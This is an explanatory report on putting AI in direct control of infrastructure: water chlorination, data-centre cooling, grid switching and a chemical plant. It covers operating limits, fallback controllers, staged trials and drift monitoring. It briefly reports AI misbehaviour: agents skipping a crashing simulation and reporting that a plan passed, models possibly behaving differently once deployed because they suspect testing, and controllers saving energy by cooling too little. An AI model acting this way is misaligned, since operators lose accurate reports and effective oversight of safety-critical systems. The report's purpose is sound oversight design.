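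Agents may also take improper shortcuts to complete a task and leave them out of their reports. An agent testing a switching plan might skip a simulation that keeps crashing and write that the plan passed.

Even a low rate of shortcuts adds up across many sites. If an agent took a shortcut in 1% of its tasks, and 400 sites each gave it one task a day, it would take about four shortcuts a day. Copies of one model are also likely to take the same shortcut in the same situation, so these would be a shared bias rather than independent errors.

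### What each mode leaves to compare with

In advisory mode, a person can catch a silent error before acting on the AI's recommendation, but only if they check something other than the AI's own inputs. An operator who tests a water sample before accepting a new dose can find the biased analyser, but comparing the recommendation with the trend chart won't reveal the problem, because the chart comes from the same analyser. On the evening of 10 January 2019, operators in the Serbian control room saw that the frequency was low and kept a 300-megawatt storage plant running that they had planned to disconnect. Nobody had yet found the frozen values in Germany, but the Serbian operators could respond without knowing about them because they had their own measurement of the frequency and the freedom to act on it.

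An advisory AI also shows operators each change it recommends. As the film on the analyser grows, the AI would keep recommending a slightly lower chlorine dose. After twenty cuts, an operator might well ask why the water suddenly needs less chlorine. An AI in direct control would make the same cuts itself and record them in a log that perhaps nobody reads.

Most of this advantage is lost when an operator routinely accepts everything, whether from automation bias or lack of time, since each approval adds a name to the record but no new evidence. In one way the record is then worse than under direct control, because an investigator may mistake twenty approvals for twenty independent checks. TenneT's staff made a similar mistake with two identical values from one signal. In veto mode, the lack of a veto can mean that the operator agreed or was absent, so the log is ambiguous unless it records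 whether anyone opened the command before the time ran out.

Direct control removes evidence of what would have happened under other decisions. In advisory mode, operators sometimes refuse or change a recommendation, and the owner can check how those cases turned out. The cases provide some evidence, though they aren't a representative sample, because operators tend to refuse recommendations in unusual situations. Under direct control, the log contains only the AI's choices and their results. If an AI cuts the reserve by 38% and no large plant fails for two years, the log shows two years of savings and no sign of the added risk.

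An owner can keep part of the missing record by having a fallback controller, the simpler one that takes over if the AI fails, calculate its own command at every step without sending it. If the gap between its commands and the AI's widens from month to month, that is worth investigating, even if nobody knows yet which is right. This method takes few resources, but it doesn't show how the equipment would have responded to the fallback controller's commands, and it can't reveal a faulty sensor that both controllers use. To see how the equipment responds, the owner has to hand the function back to the operators or the simpler controller on randomly chosen days. That gives up some of the AI's benefit and is only possible where the operators or the simpler controller can still run the function safely.

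## Setting limits on what the AI may command

An owner can give an AI direct control and still block some of its commands. Operating limits define which commands the AI may send and which states it must keep the system in. Ordinary software or hardware can enforce these limits in milliseconds, and it applies them equally strictly to every command. But a command inside the limits can still be wrong, so the owner also has to decide how much damage an allowed command could do.

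### Kinds of limit

Suppose an AI chooses the chlorine setpoint at a water plant. The owner can restrict it in several ways.

| Limit | Example | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed range | The setpoint must stay between 0.6 and 1.5 milligrams per litre | A wrong value inside the range |
| Rate limit | The setpoint may move by at most 0.1 an hour | A slow move in the wrong direction |
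| List of permitted actions | The AI can change the setpoint but has no access to valves | A permitted action at the wrong time |
| Check against a physical model | Software calculates the chlorine left at the far end of the pipes and blocks the command if it is too low | Mistakes in the model or its inputs |

The limits work better together. With a rate limit of 0.1 an hour, an operator who checks the screen every three hours never finds the setpoint more than 0.3 from where it was. But the setpoint could still move from 1.0 to 3.4 in a day, and only the range limit prevents that. On a power grid, the physical model can be the program that control rooms already use to work out the effects of a line failure, so running the AI's commands through it first takes fairly little extra work.

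If a command breaks a limit, the checker can reject it or replace it with the nearest allowed one. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses replacement in a data centre's cooling system. When the AI sends a command *a*, the checker substitutes the allowed command *a′* that minimises the distance ‖a′ − a‖. With one setpoint and an upper limit of 1.5, a command of 1.8 becomes 1.5. With several setpoints, the nearest allowed combination may perform poorly, because the AI chose its settings to work together. Zhang and colleagues therefore also test each candidate controller in a simulation of the plant before using it.

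*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews research in which replacing unsafe commands with safe ones, combined with training on existing controllers' behaviour, led to far fewer temperature violations than penalising violations during training did. But replacement can hide a fault. If the checker silently changes a command of 18 to 1.5, just as it would change 1.8, nobody learns that the AI has gone badly wrong. A command far outside the range should raise an alarm and probably end the AI's control.

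Lists of permitted actions matter most for language-model agents. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompts are not enforceable constraints and that a separate system has to govern what the model proposes. An agent instructed not to open breakers may still open one, unless its connection to the grid has no command for doing so.

### A fallback that takes over in time

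In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for using a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify. It adds two simpler parts: a fallback controller that performs less well but has been thoroughly tested, and a monitor that switches control to the fallback when the system gets too close to danger. Safety then depends on the fallback and the monitor, so the complicated controller can be an AI.

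The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still recover. Suppose a server room must stay below 27 °C, and the worst allowed command would heat it by 0.2 °C a minute. The monitor checks the temperature every 5 minutes, and the fallback needs up to 10 minutes to stop the rise. If *v* is the fastest rise, then

switching temperature = limit − v × (time between checks + recovery time) = 27 − 0.2 × (5 + 10) = 24 °C

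A warmer room usually needs less cooling energy, so the three-degree margin costs money. Two changes would reduce the margin without requiring a better AI. Checking every minute would raise the switching temperature to 24.8 °C, and a rate limit that halved *v* would raise it to 25.5 °C even with the slower checks.

By the same calculation, Simplex doesn't help if a wrong command does its harm before any fallback could reverse it. No switching point is safe in that case, so the checker has to block the command beforehand. The fallback also has to be able to run the system by itself, with sensors that still work. If the fallback is an operator, handing over control is itself difficult.

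### One command through all the layers

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes such a design in unusual detail. Google, its AI lab DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane let an AI run the cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. These plants chill water and pump it through the buildings. Trane's fixed rules normally determined the settings. The AI learned from the plants' data and chose 12 settings every five minutes, such as the water temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps to run.

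One command went through these steps (the example temperatures in step 3 are invented):

1. The AI read 50 measurements. If one was missing, the software filled a short gap with a recent value.
2. The software listed possible combinations of settings. Each setting had a range, such as 40 to 52 °F for a chiller's water, and 59 limits applied to the commands. They cut roughly 10 million combinations to about 100,000.
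3. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 limited quantities, such as the temperature of the water supply. The software added the spread of the ten predictions to their average and discarded any combination over a limit. With a limit of 45 °F, a prediction of 44.7 with a spread of 0.5 was out, and 44.3 with a spread of 0.4 stayed in.
4. The AI usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty where the networks disagreed. One time in twenty it tried a less certain option in order to learn.
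5. The building's own control system ran its safety checks, and could change the command before passing it on.
6. The controller inside each chiller adjusted the machine to reach its new setpoint.

Control returned to Trane's rules if no combination met the limits, if a bug stopped the AI from producing a command, or if a measured value broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount. Staff at either company could also switch the AI off. Only a person could switch it back on, which kept the plant from switching back and forth between the two controllers.

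The local equipment also needs a timer that switches to the fallback if no new command arrives within, say, ten minutes, because a crashed AI can't report its own failure. There should also be a strict limit on how long old readings can replace missing data. Using a reading from five minutes ago does little harm in a cooling plant, but TenneT's controller in Germany used frozen values for almost two days.

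The learned model was poorly suited to one limit: to prevent wear, no chiller could switch on or off more than once every two hours. The networks' predictions covered only the next 15 minutes, so they could not be used to predict whether the plant would need a chiller again an hour after stopping it. The engineers therefore wrote rules for when to switch chillers on or off, instead of leaving that decision to the model.

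### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

Luo and colleagues based their system on one that Google already used to cool its data centres, which began in advisory mode in 2016. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) write that operators found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked for similar energy savings without the manual work. The operators therefore wanted direct control to reduce their workload rather than to act faster, since a person can usually take a few minutes to adjust cooling settings.

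By August 2018 the AI directly controlled the cooling of several data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the results of possible actions and discarded the actions it had little confidence in. Software in the cloud checked the chosen action against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked it against its own limits. The second check is useful because it still works if the cloud software fails or something corrupts the command on the way.

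Operators could switch smoothly from AI control to the site's fixed rules at any time. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically went to a neutral state.

Gamble and Gao report that at launch, the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% below. They attribute the improvement to the growing amount of training data. But comparing a system with its own past can't separate the AI's contribution from other changes at the sites.

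The best-known figure is older and less well supported. In 2016 Google reported that the recommendations had reduced cooling energy by up to 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics later objected that the claim lacked peer review and reproducibility. The 40% figure is a maximum and the 30% figure is an average, so comparing them does not show that advice saves more than control. Google had also deliberately kept the AI within a narrow range at first, accepting smaller savings.

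### Results since 2018

For a fairer comparison, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rules for three months at each site. The analysis left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so a typical plant might gain more. The savings shrank on hot days with high demand, when the equipment ran near its maximum and the AI had fewer choices.

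*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a learned controller in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The controller ran for over 2,000 hours in total without breaking a temperature limit, and the cooling units in the rooms used 14 to 21% less energy relative to the servers' energy use. In the second room, the units drew about 37 kilowatts before and 30 afterwards, while the servers drew around 600. The AI tended to slow the fans and let in slightly more cold water. The reported saving excludes the energy used to chill that water, so it may be smaller for the whole building.

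The same team compared several learned controllers in a small test room. Two of them used little energy but let the room get too warm. This is a good argument for limits, because an AI trained to save energy may do so simply by cooling less.

Other recent results are less direct. Zhang and colleagues report savings of up to 4.09% in a simulation calibrated to a real data centre. The vendor FLUIX AI (2026) announced in June that its system had directly controlled the cooling at a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, for several months, within limits set by the operators. Conditions stayed within contractual limits throughout. The saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day, about 17 kilowatts on average, is a model estimate.

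Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such figures are not always comparable and may not predict what another operator would save. Operators seem to share this caution. In Uptime's 2026 survey, reported by Techstrong IT, they trusted AI far less to change equipment settings by itself than to predict maintenance needs. The share who believed AI reduces human error fell 11 percentage points in a year, to 40%.

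Cooling is also an easier case than most infrastructure, because temperatures change over minutes and the system can fall back on proven fixed rules. These results support direct control within limits for slow functions with a good fallback, but they are weak evidence for letting an AI switch transmission lines.

### What agencies and suppliers recommend

Nine cybersecurity agencies from seven countries recommend a more cautious start in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. CISA in the US and ASD's ACSC in Australia led the work. The agencies advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. They say owners who do use AI should limit its active control of equipment without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They don't forbid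 such control, and they leave owners to decide how much is acceptable for each function.

The agencies are firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). These models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies expect them to be used mainly in business systems, possibly on data exported from the OT network, while narrower predictive models run closer to the equipment.

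CISA and ASD's ACSC also call for failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the switch, and add AI failures to their existing safety procedures. These measures matter most for functions that run too fast for a person to approve each action.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) proposes a sharper rule. The paper comes from a working group under the International Society of Automation, with members from control system suppliers such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, but it is not an official position of the society. Its "bright-line criteria" separate generative AI, which includes language models, from other machine learning.

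| If the controlled system fails | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme consequences, such as a cascading blackout | Guides the operator, who makes every decision | May act alone |
| Moderate consequences | Informs the operator, who makes every decision | May act alone |
| Minor consequences | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The working group's reason is that generative AI can respond differently to the same input, so tests can't establish what it will do. It regards other machine learning as deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and therefore testable.

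This is a good reason to keep generative AI away from critical commands, and the agencies largely agree, but it doesn't justify letting other learned models act alone in the most dangerous systems. If a deterministic model turns a fouled sensor's reading into a wrong setpoint, it will repeat the error every time it gets the same inputs. Engineers can't test every combination of 50 measurements, and some models change after testing, as when Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day.

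The working group's own fictional example supports the same conclusion. An operator follows a wrong machine-learning forecast when setting the limit for a car-charging station, and the local power line overloads. The agencies make no such exception for machine learning, which seems safer. The suppliers also have a commercial interest in the right-hand column, because they sell such products.

### Actions that are cheap to undo

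Earthquake warnings trigger the kinds of actions that suit direct control. Seismometers near the source detect the first, weaker waves, and an electronic alert can reach a city before the strong shaking, often by only seconds. Japan's high-speed trains brake automatically on such warnings, and BART trains around San Francisco have slowed automatically on them since 2012. Some water utilities close valves so that broken pipes don't drain their tanks.

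Even ten seconds of warning lets a train slow from 110 kilometres an hour to about 63, if it brakes by 1.3 metres per second every second. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, the train loses about two-thirds of it before the shaking arrives. If the driver needed those ten seconds to read and confirm the alert, the train would still be travelling at full speed when the shaking began.

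Some alerts are false. On 4 December 2025 the US warning system, ShakeAlert, announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. As with human review, the owner can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. If *P* is the chance that strong shaking is coming, H the harm that the action prevents and L the cost of acting for nothing, then acting pays when

P · H > (1 − P) · L, or P > L / (H + L)

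Suppose slowing a train needlessly does 1 unit of harm, and slowing it before real earthquake shaking prevents 1,000 units. The train should then brake even if the chance of shaking is only about 1 in 1,000. Shutting off a city's gas requires a higher chance, because technicians may have to visit every building afterwards to restore the supply safely. If a needless shutoff does 200 units of harm and a justified one prevents 1,000, the chance of strong shaking has to be above 1 in 6.

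An operator may be able to reverse a command on a screen in a second, but the owner has to consider how long it would take to reverse the command's effects. Opening a breaker by mistake may be harmless if a second line supplies the same customers, but not if the line is a hospital's only supply. The owner also has to consider indirect harm. Sudden braking can injure standing passengers, and operators who see many false alerts may switch the automation off.

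Earthquake responses generally follow fixed rules that people set long before an alert arrives. These responses support the case for direct control of actions that cause little disruption and can be reversed, whether or not a learned model gives the command.

### What limits cannot do

Limits stop large wrong commands but let small ones through, including errors that repeat unnoticed for months. They also depend on accurate sensors. In one of the plants in Luo and colleagues' study, a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main thermometer showed 45 °F. This was useful if the main thermometer was right, but if it read too low, the AI would have been supplying water that was too warm while every check passed.

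Owners can allow for sensor errors when they choose the range of setpoints the AI may command. If the chlorine level must not fall below 0.2 milligrams per litre, and the analyser could read 0.3 too high before a hand test revealed the error, the lowest safe setpoint is 0.5 plus a margin for imperfect control.

It is also hard to write down every limit. The managers of the plants in Luo and colleagues' study could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never needed to list all the rules behind that judgement. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, which left the AI with no permitted command. Others were too tight, and the engineers relaxed them after finding several cases in which Trane's rules had produced a sensible action that the AI would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it.

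Tight limits can sacrifice much of the benefit. In Zhan and colleagues' second server room, the saving was 14% when the AI controlled four of the cooling units, 16% with six and 20% with all of them, though the tests were months apart. If a wrong command could do little harm, the extra savings may justify wider limits. For a chlorine dose or a transmission breaker, a few percent more efficiency is rarely worth much extra risk, and the owner may do better to keep the limits tight or leave the function in approval mode.

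## Moving in stages from trial to live authority

Operating limits cap the damage from a wrong command, but the owner still needs evidence that wrong commands will be rare. The safest approach is to collect this evidence in stages, each testing something the previous one could not, and to give the AI authority only as the results justify it.

### The stages in order

An AI that chooses the chlorine setpoint at a water plant can move to live authority in stages. Engineers first run it on last year's records and then in a simulator. They then run it in shadow mode, in which the AI receives live data and software records its output, but operators don't see the output and nothing executes it. After that, the AI advises operators, then acts with their approval, and then directly controls one reversible action at one plant, such as small setpoint changes. The owner adds other actions or plants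 only after these stages.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Stop or go back if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay of past data | How the AI responds to recorded conditions, including old faults | What would have happened after a different action | The AI breaks a limit or misses a fault that operators caught |
| Simulator | The results of the AI's own actions, even in emergencies | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong | The AI fails a planned emergency or does no better than existing automation |
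| Shadow mode | Whether the AI copes with live data, gaps and delays | The effects of its actions, or how operators react to it | Engineers can't explain a large disagreement with operators |
| Advice | Whether operators understand the recommendations and catch wrong ones | How the AI performs when nobody filters its output | Operators catch too few planted errors or do worse than without the AI |
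| Approval | Whether commands reach the equipment correctly and in time | The same | Requests pile up, or an operator has to stop a dangerous command |
| Direct control of one reversible action at one site | How the AI performs when its own actions determine what it sees next | Rare emergencies and conditions at other sites | A measured value breaks a limit, or the fallback controller fails to take over |
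| Wider authority | Errors that sites share, and how their actions interact | Conditions that have not yet occurred | Several sites err in the same direction |

The owner should write down these thresholds, with numbers, before each stage begins and name someone who can stop the trial, because after a year of work a project team will be tempted to explain away a bad result. How far the trial should go back depends on the cause. A broken data link may only require a repair and a repeat of the same stage. If the AI makes a bad decision in a situation it handled well in the simulator, the simulator is probably wrong too, and engineers have to correct it before they trust its other results.

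Some functions should stop at approval mode, because it may already deliver most of the benefit. A controller that has to act within a second can't wait for approval, so it has to move straight from shadow mode to direct control. Its simulator tests then have to be more thorough and its first operating limits tighter.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the AI fails in a share *p* of its decisions, and the decisions are independent. The chance of getting through *n* decisions without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

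(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, or 25,920 in 90 days. If none of them fails, the bound on its failure rate is 3/25,920, or 1 in 8,640. The controller makes 8,640 decisions every 30 days, so it could still fail up to about once a month. Lowering the bound to one failure a year would take three years without a failure.

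The bound is weaker when decisions are correlated, as when a fouled sensor or a heatwave affects hundreds in a row. In the extreme case where all the decisions in a day succeed or fail together, the owner has 90 trials instead of 25,920, and the bound is one day in 30. Failures could still happen about once a month, but each would be 288 wrong decisions instead of one. If conditions last 15 days at a time, the trial covers only six independent periods. The shortcut is too rough for so few, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of failure in 39% of periods.

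A quarter without emergencies gives almost no evidence about how an AI would handle one, however many routine decisions went well. If a grid averages two emergencies a year, the chance of having none in 90 days is about 61%. Even if the AI handles one emergency correctly, the 95% confidence upper bound on its failure rate in emergencies is still 95%. To bring that bound below 10%, the AI would have to handle 29 in a row, which would take more than 14 years at that rate. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulators, which are hardest to check in emergency conditions because engineers have so few real examples.

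An owner can also get a clean record by repeating the trial often enough. An AI that fails once a month on average has only a 5% chance of getting through 90 days without a failure. But if the owner restarts the clock after every failure, the AI will complete a clean 90 days after about 19 months on average, even if nobody has improved it. The owner should therefore count the failures from every attempt, unless engineers have found and fixed the cause. However, the old record may not apply to an AI that has been fixed or retrained.

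It helps to count near misses as well as failures. Near misses, such as commands that the limits blocked and takeovers by the fallback controller, are much more common than actual harm, so a worrying trend in them shows up sooner.

### Why shadow results may not carry over

In shadow mode, the AI's decisions don't affect the system, so its errors can't accumulate. For example, an AI might recommend drawing 0.1 megawatt-hours too much from a 20-megawatt-hour battery every five minutes. Each recommendation starts from the charge the operators left in the battery, so each looks only slightly wrong. Under direct control, the errors would add up, and after 200 steps, or about 17 hours, they would equal the battery's capacity.

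The recorded data also show only the results of the operators' actions, which may differ from the results the AI's actions would have had. If the AI would have raised the chlorine setpoint to 1.2 and the operator left it at 1.0, the log doesn't show what would have happened at 1.2. Engineers can look at the times when the operator did what the AI recommended, but these are mostly routine cases in which almost any sensible controller would do the same.

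In shadow mode, operators don't see the AI's output, so they watch the process as they always have. Once advice appears on the screen, some will check less and others will reject good recommendations, as in the experiments on human review. The operators and the AI together could therefore perform worse than either's shadow-mode record suggests. Agreement between them also becomes weaker evidence that the AI chose well, because the operators may have copied its choice.

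Recent language models often suspect that they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Trials of language-model agents are therefore even harder to interpret, because the agents could behave differently in live use.

### Grid-control contests and what followed

The best-known simulator trials for the power grid are the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French grid operator RTE helped run from 2019 to 2023. In a presentation at TU Delft, the organisers said the goal was an assistant that recommends remedies to human operators, but in the contests the AI acted alone. Every five simulated minutes, it could reroute power by switching lines on or off or changing how they connected inside a substation. Some editions added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning. A run ended early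 if the grid could no longer supply its customers.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces how the leading methods changed. Early winners used neural networks that learned by trial and error. The 2022 winner used tree search, which simulates sequences of actions before choosing one, and the leading 2023 entry combined a learned policy with hand-written rules. Programs that used no trial-and-error learning finished in the top three several times. Zetto and colleagues suggest that search and knowledge of physics may contribute more to success than the learned policy does.

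Researchers still use the contests' simulator. Zetto and colleagues tested tree search on its 14-substation grid. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) tested a learned controller on three sizes of grid and, on the largest, compared it with a version of the 2023 winner. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) tested standard learning algorithms in collaboration with grid operators.

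| Simulated grid | Controller | Average share of the run survived | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 substations, four weeks | Tree search | 98% | Zetto and colleagues |
| 14 substations, one week | New learned controller | 100% | Dogoulis and Cordy |
| 36 substations, one week, planned maintenance | New learned controller | 88% | Dogoulis and Cordy |
| 118 substations, one week, forced outages | 2023 winner, switching only | 36% | Dogoulis and Cordy |
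| 118 substations, one week, forced outages | New learned controller | 22% | Dogoulis and Cordy |
| 36 or 118 substations, one month | Best standard algorithm on each grid | 19 to 29% | Marchesini and colleagues |

The small grid is nearly solved as a benchmark, but the scores are less impressive as evidence of safety. If blackouts were equally likely at any time, surviving an average of 98.4% of the four weeks would mean that about 3% of runs ended in a blackout. The perfect score comes from only five simulated weeks, which by the formula above is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% a week.

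The low scores on the larger grids exaggerate the problem somewhat. Most of these controllers could only switch equipment, whereas a real operator can also ask power plants to change their output. The opponent could disconnect up to three lines at once, and Marchesini and colleagues limited each algorithm to 48 hours of computing. But the simulator is easier than reality in some ways. Marchesini and colleagues point out that it uses synthetic data, that real grids can have thousands of connection points, and that real operators must ensure the grid can survive losing any single component.

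### Outages that were not in the training data

de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, tested directly what happens when conditions differ from those in training. Two of the three work at TenneT, the grid operator that built GridOptions. They trained neural networks to copy a slow program that finds good switching actions by simulating many of them. Then they tested the networks with two lines out of service, one at a time, that had always been available in training. A plain network takes in all the measurements as one long list, while a graph network also takes in which pieces of equipment are connected.

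| | Familiar outages | Unfamiliar outages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network, actions that match the slow program's | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Graph network, actions that match the slow program's | 78.5% | 65.1% |
| Plain network, simulated days completed | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Graph network, simulated days completed | 87.8% | 88.0% |

The figures for familiar outages in the first two rows also include data from the intact grid. The plain network's accuracy fell by more than half, yet it completed almost as many days, probably because several different actions often solve the same problem. An owner who had only replayed past data would have seen the fall in accuracy but learned little about its consequences. High accuracy can also hide serious failures, if an AI matches the operators in 99% of cases and the other 1% are the dangerous ones.

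With unfamiliar outages, checking each action in the simulator first raised the share of days the plain network completed without a blackout from 83.7% to 87.9%. Handing control to the strongest slow program whenever a line overloaded raised it to 94.5%, which still means a blackout on about one day in 18. These days were deliberately difficult, with two forced outages in each, so the figure isn't a forecast for a real grid. The results suggest that every trial should include the checks and the fallback controller, since the AI alone can perform very differently from the complete system.

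Graph networks trained on small power grids do worse on larger ones, according to the research reviewed in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026). Success at one small utility is therefore limited evidence that the same software will work at a bigger one.

Language-model agents have also had trouble with larger systems. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports on an agent that tries to repair simulated grids with readings outside their limits. Its repair rate fell from 61.5% on a grid with 14 connection points to 46.2% with 30 and 23.1% with 57, partly because it ran out of allowed steps on the larger grids.

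*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents could find the 20 most damaging pairs of line failures among 1,035 possibilities, with only 80 checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 30% of them on average, compared with 8% for random checks. A simple rule that first checks the pairs of lines carrying the most power relative to their limits found 52%, and the agents had a tool that could have given them this ranking. None of the four language models tried to reduce the overloads they found, though they had a tool for that too. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the 30% is probably out of date, but comparing an agent with a simple rule is still a good test for any new model.

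*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) tested four agents on three planning tasks. They generally did well, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which needed the fewest steps, missed a critical line failure. In one task, the agents put cost ahead of whether the grid could operate because cost came first in the prompt. A trial with a single prompt could easily miss this weakness, so testers should reword the instructions and change their order.

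### A chemical plant that moved to live control

A plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, went through most of the stages, and its owner has published more about them than most owners do. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not managed this, mainly because rain and changes in temperature disturbed the process.

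The chemical company JSR, whose rubber business later became ENEOS Materials, worked with the control-system supplier Yokogawa on a learned controller. According to Yokogawa (2022), the controller first learned in a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then tested it on past data, including how it responded to old problems. When they tested it on live data, they also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

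Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the AI next spent about six months advising operators, who reviewed its valve settings and typed in those they accepted. If engineers couldn't explain the AI's behaviour or the energy saving was unclear, they sent it back for more training. The plant then skipped approval mode and gave the AI direct control of the two valves, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to the conventional control system at any time.

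The first live run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. By the same arithmetic as before, 840 hours without a failure are still consistent with up to about one failure every 12 days, so it was sensible to keep calling the run a test. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The AI turned out to be right, but in a real emergency such a call would waste time. Before live control begins, operators should know that they may stop the AI without asking.

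The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, with outdoor temperatures varying by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, but doesn't describe a test that alternated between the AI and the operators under similar conditions. Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the model stayed the same. The 2023 announcement says the model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, while the later customer story says a new version started in April 2022. If it was a new version, the first 35 days are weaker evidence about the controller the plant adopted.

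An ENEOS Materials manager quoted by Control Global said that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. This is a strong record for a learned controller, though four years without a failure would still be consistent with a rate of about one every 16 months. Yokogawa sells the product and sponsored Control Global's coverage, and companies rarely publicise failed trials. The plant was also a fairly low-risk place to start, since the AI moved only two valves and the company could test the butadiene before shipping it. Staff now want to use the AI in the next part of the plant, where the butadiene becomes rubber, and expect that to be harder. Because the process there is different, the new controller should start again in the simulator.

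## Monitoring the system and keeping people able to take over

An AI that passed its trials can still get worse through drift. The owner has to notice the decline while it is small and keep records of what the AI did. Someone also has to be able to run the function without the AI. This becomes harder the longer the AI runs well, because operators get less practice.

### Detecting a small, lasting shift

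When the chlorine analyser at the water plant read 0.2 milligrams per litre too high, the only visible sign was a fall in the dose from 2.5 to 2.3. If the dose normally varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 0.4, the fall is half a standard deviation, so an operator looking at a chart would probably miss it.

The usual control chart sounds an alarm when a single reading lies more than three standard deviations from the normal average. After this shift, only about one reading in 155 is that far out. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations instead. If *y* is the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds the normal average, the chart keeps one sum for high readings and one for low readings:

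high sum = max(0, previous high sum + y − k)

low sum = max(0, previous low sum − y − k)

The alarm sounds when either sum exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from building up. If three doses in a row are 0.8, 1.4 and 0.3 standard deviations low and *k* is 0.5, the low sum is 0.3, then 1.2, then 1.0. None of these doses is unusual alone, but if the doses stay low, the sum eventually passes *h*.

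*Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, an article from the statistics software maker JMP, compares the two charts for *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. With one reading an hour, its figures can be read as hours.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average time to alarm, three-sigma chart | Average time to alarm, CUSUM chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (false alarm) | 370 hours (15 days) | 465 hours (19 days) |
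| 0.25 | 281 hours | 139 hours |
| 0.5 | 155 hours (6.5 days) | 38 hours (1.6 days) |
| 1 | 44 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 | 6.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 3 | 2.0 hours | 2.6 hours |

The CUSUM chart detects the half-deviation shift four times as fast as the three-sigma chart and gives fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is faster only for shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations, so it makes sense to run both. Detection can also take much longer than average. One time in twenty, the three-sigma chart would take more than 19 days to detect the fall in the dose.

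Engineers usually set *k* to half the shift they want to detect quickly, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, so a *k* of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. It exactly cancels a shift of half a standard deviation, and the sum then reaches 5 only by chance. By a standard approximation, lowering *k* to 0.25 and raising *h* to about 8.4 would keep false alarms as rare and shorten the average detection time for this smaller shift from 38 hours to about 30.

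All these times assume independent, normally distributed readings, as does the software in Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024). SigmaXL, a software maker, notes that CUSUM figures of this kind also assume that the shift is present from the start and that the average and standard deviation are known, which is unlikely in practice. Hourly doses are rarely independent, because a muddy river stays muddy for days. Low readings then follow one another even when nothing is wrong, and false alarms can become many times more frequent. Engineers can reduce this problem by predicting the dose from the river's condition and charting the difference between the predicted and actual doses. They should not let the software keep updating the normal average, because a slow drift would gradually be absorbed into it and go undetected.

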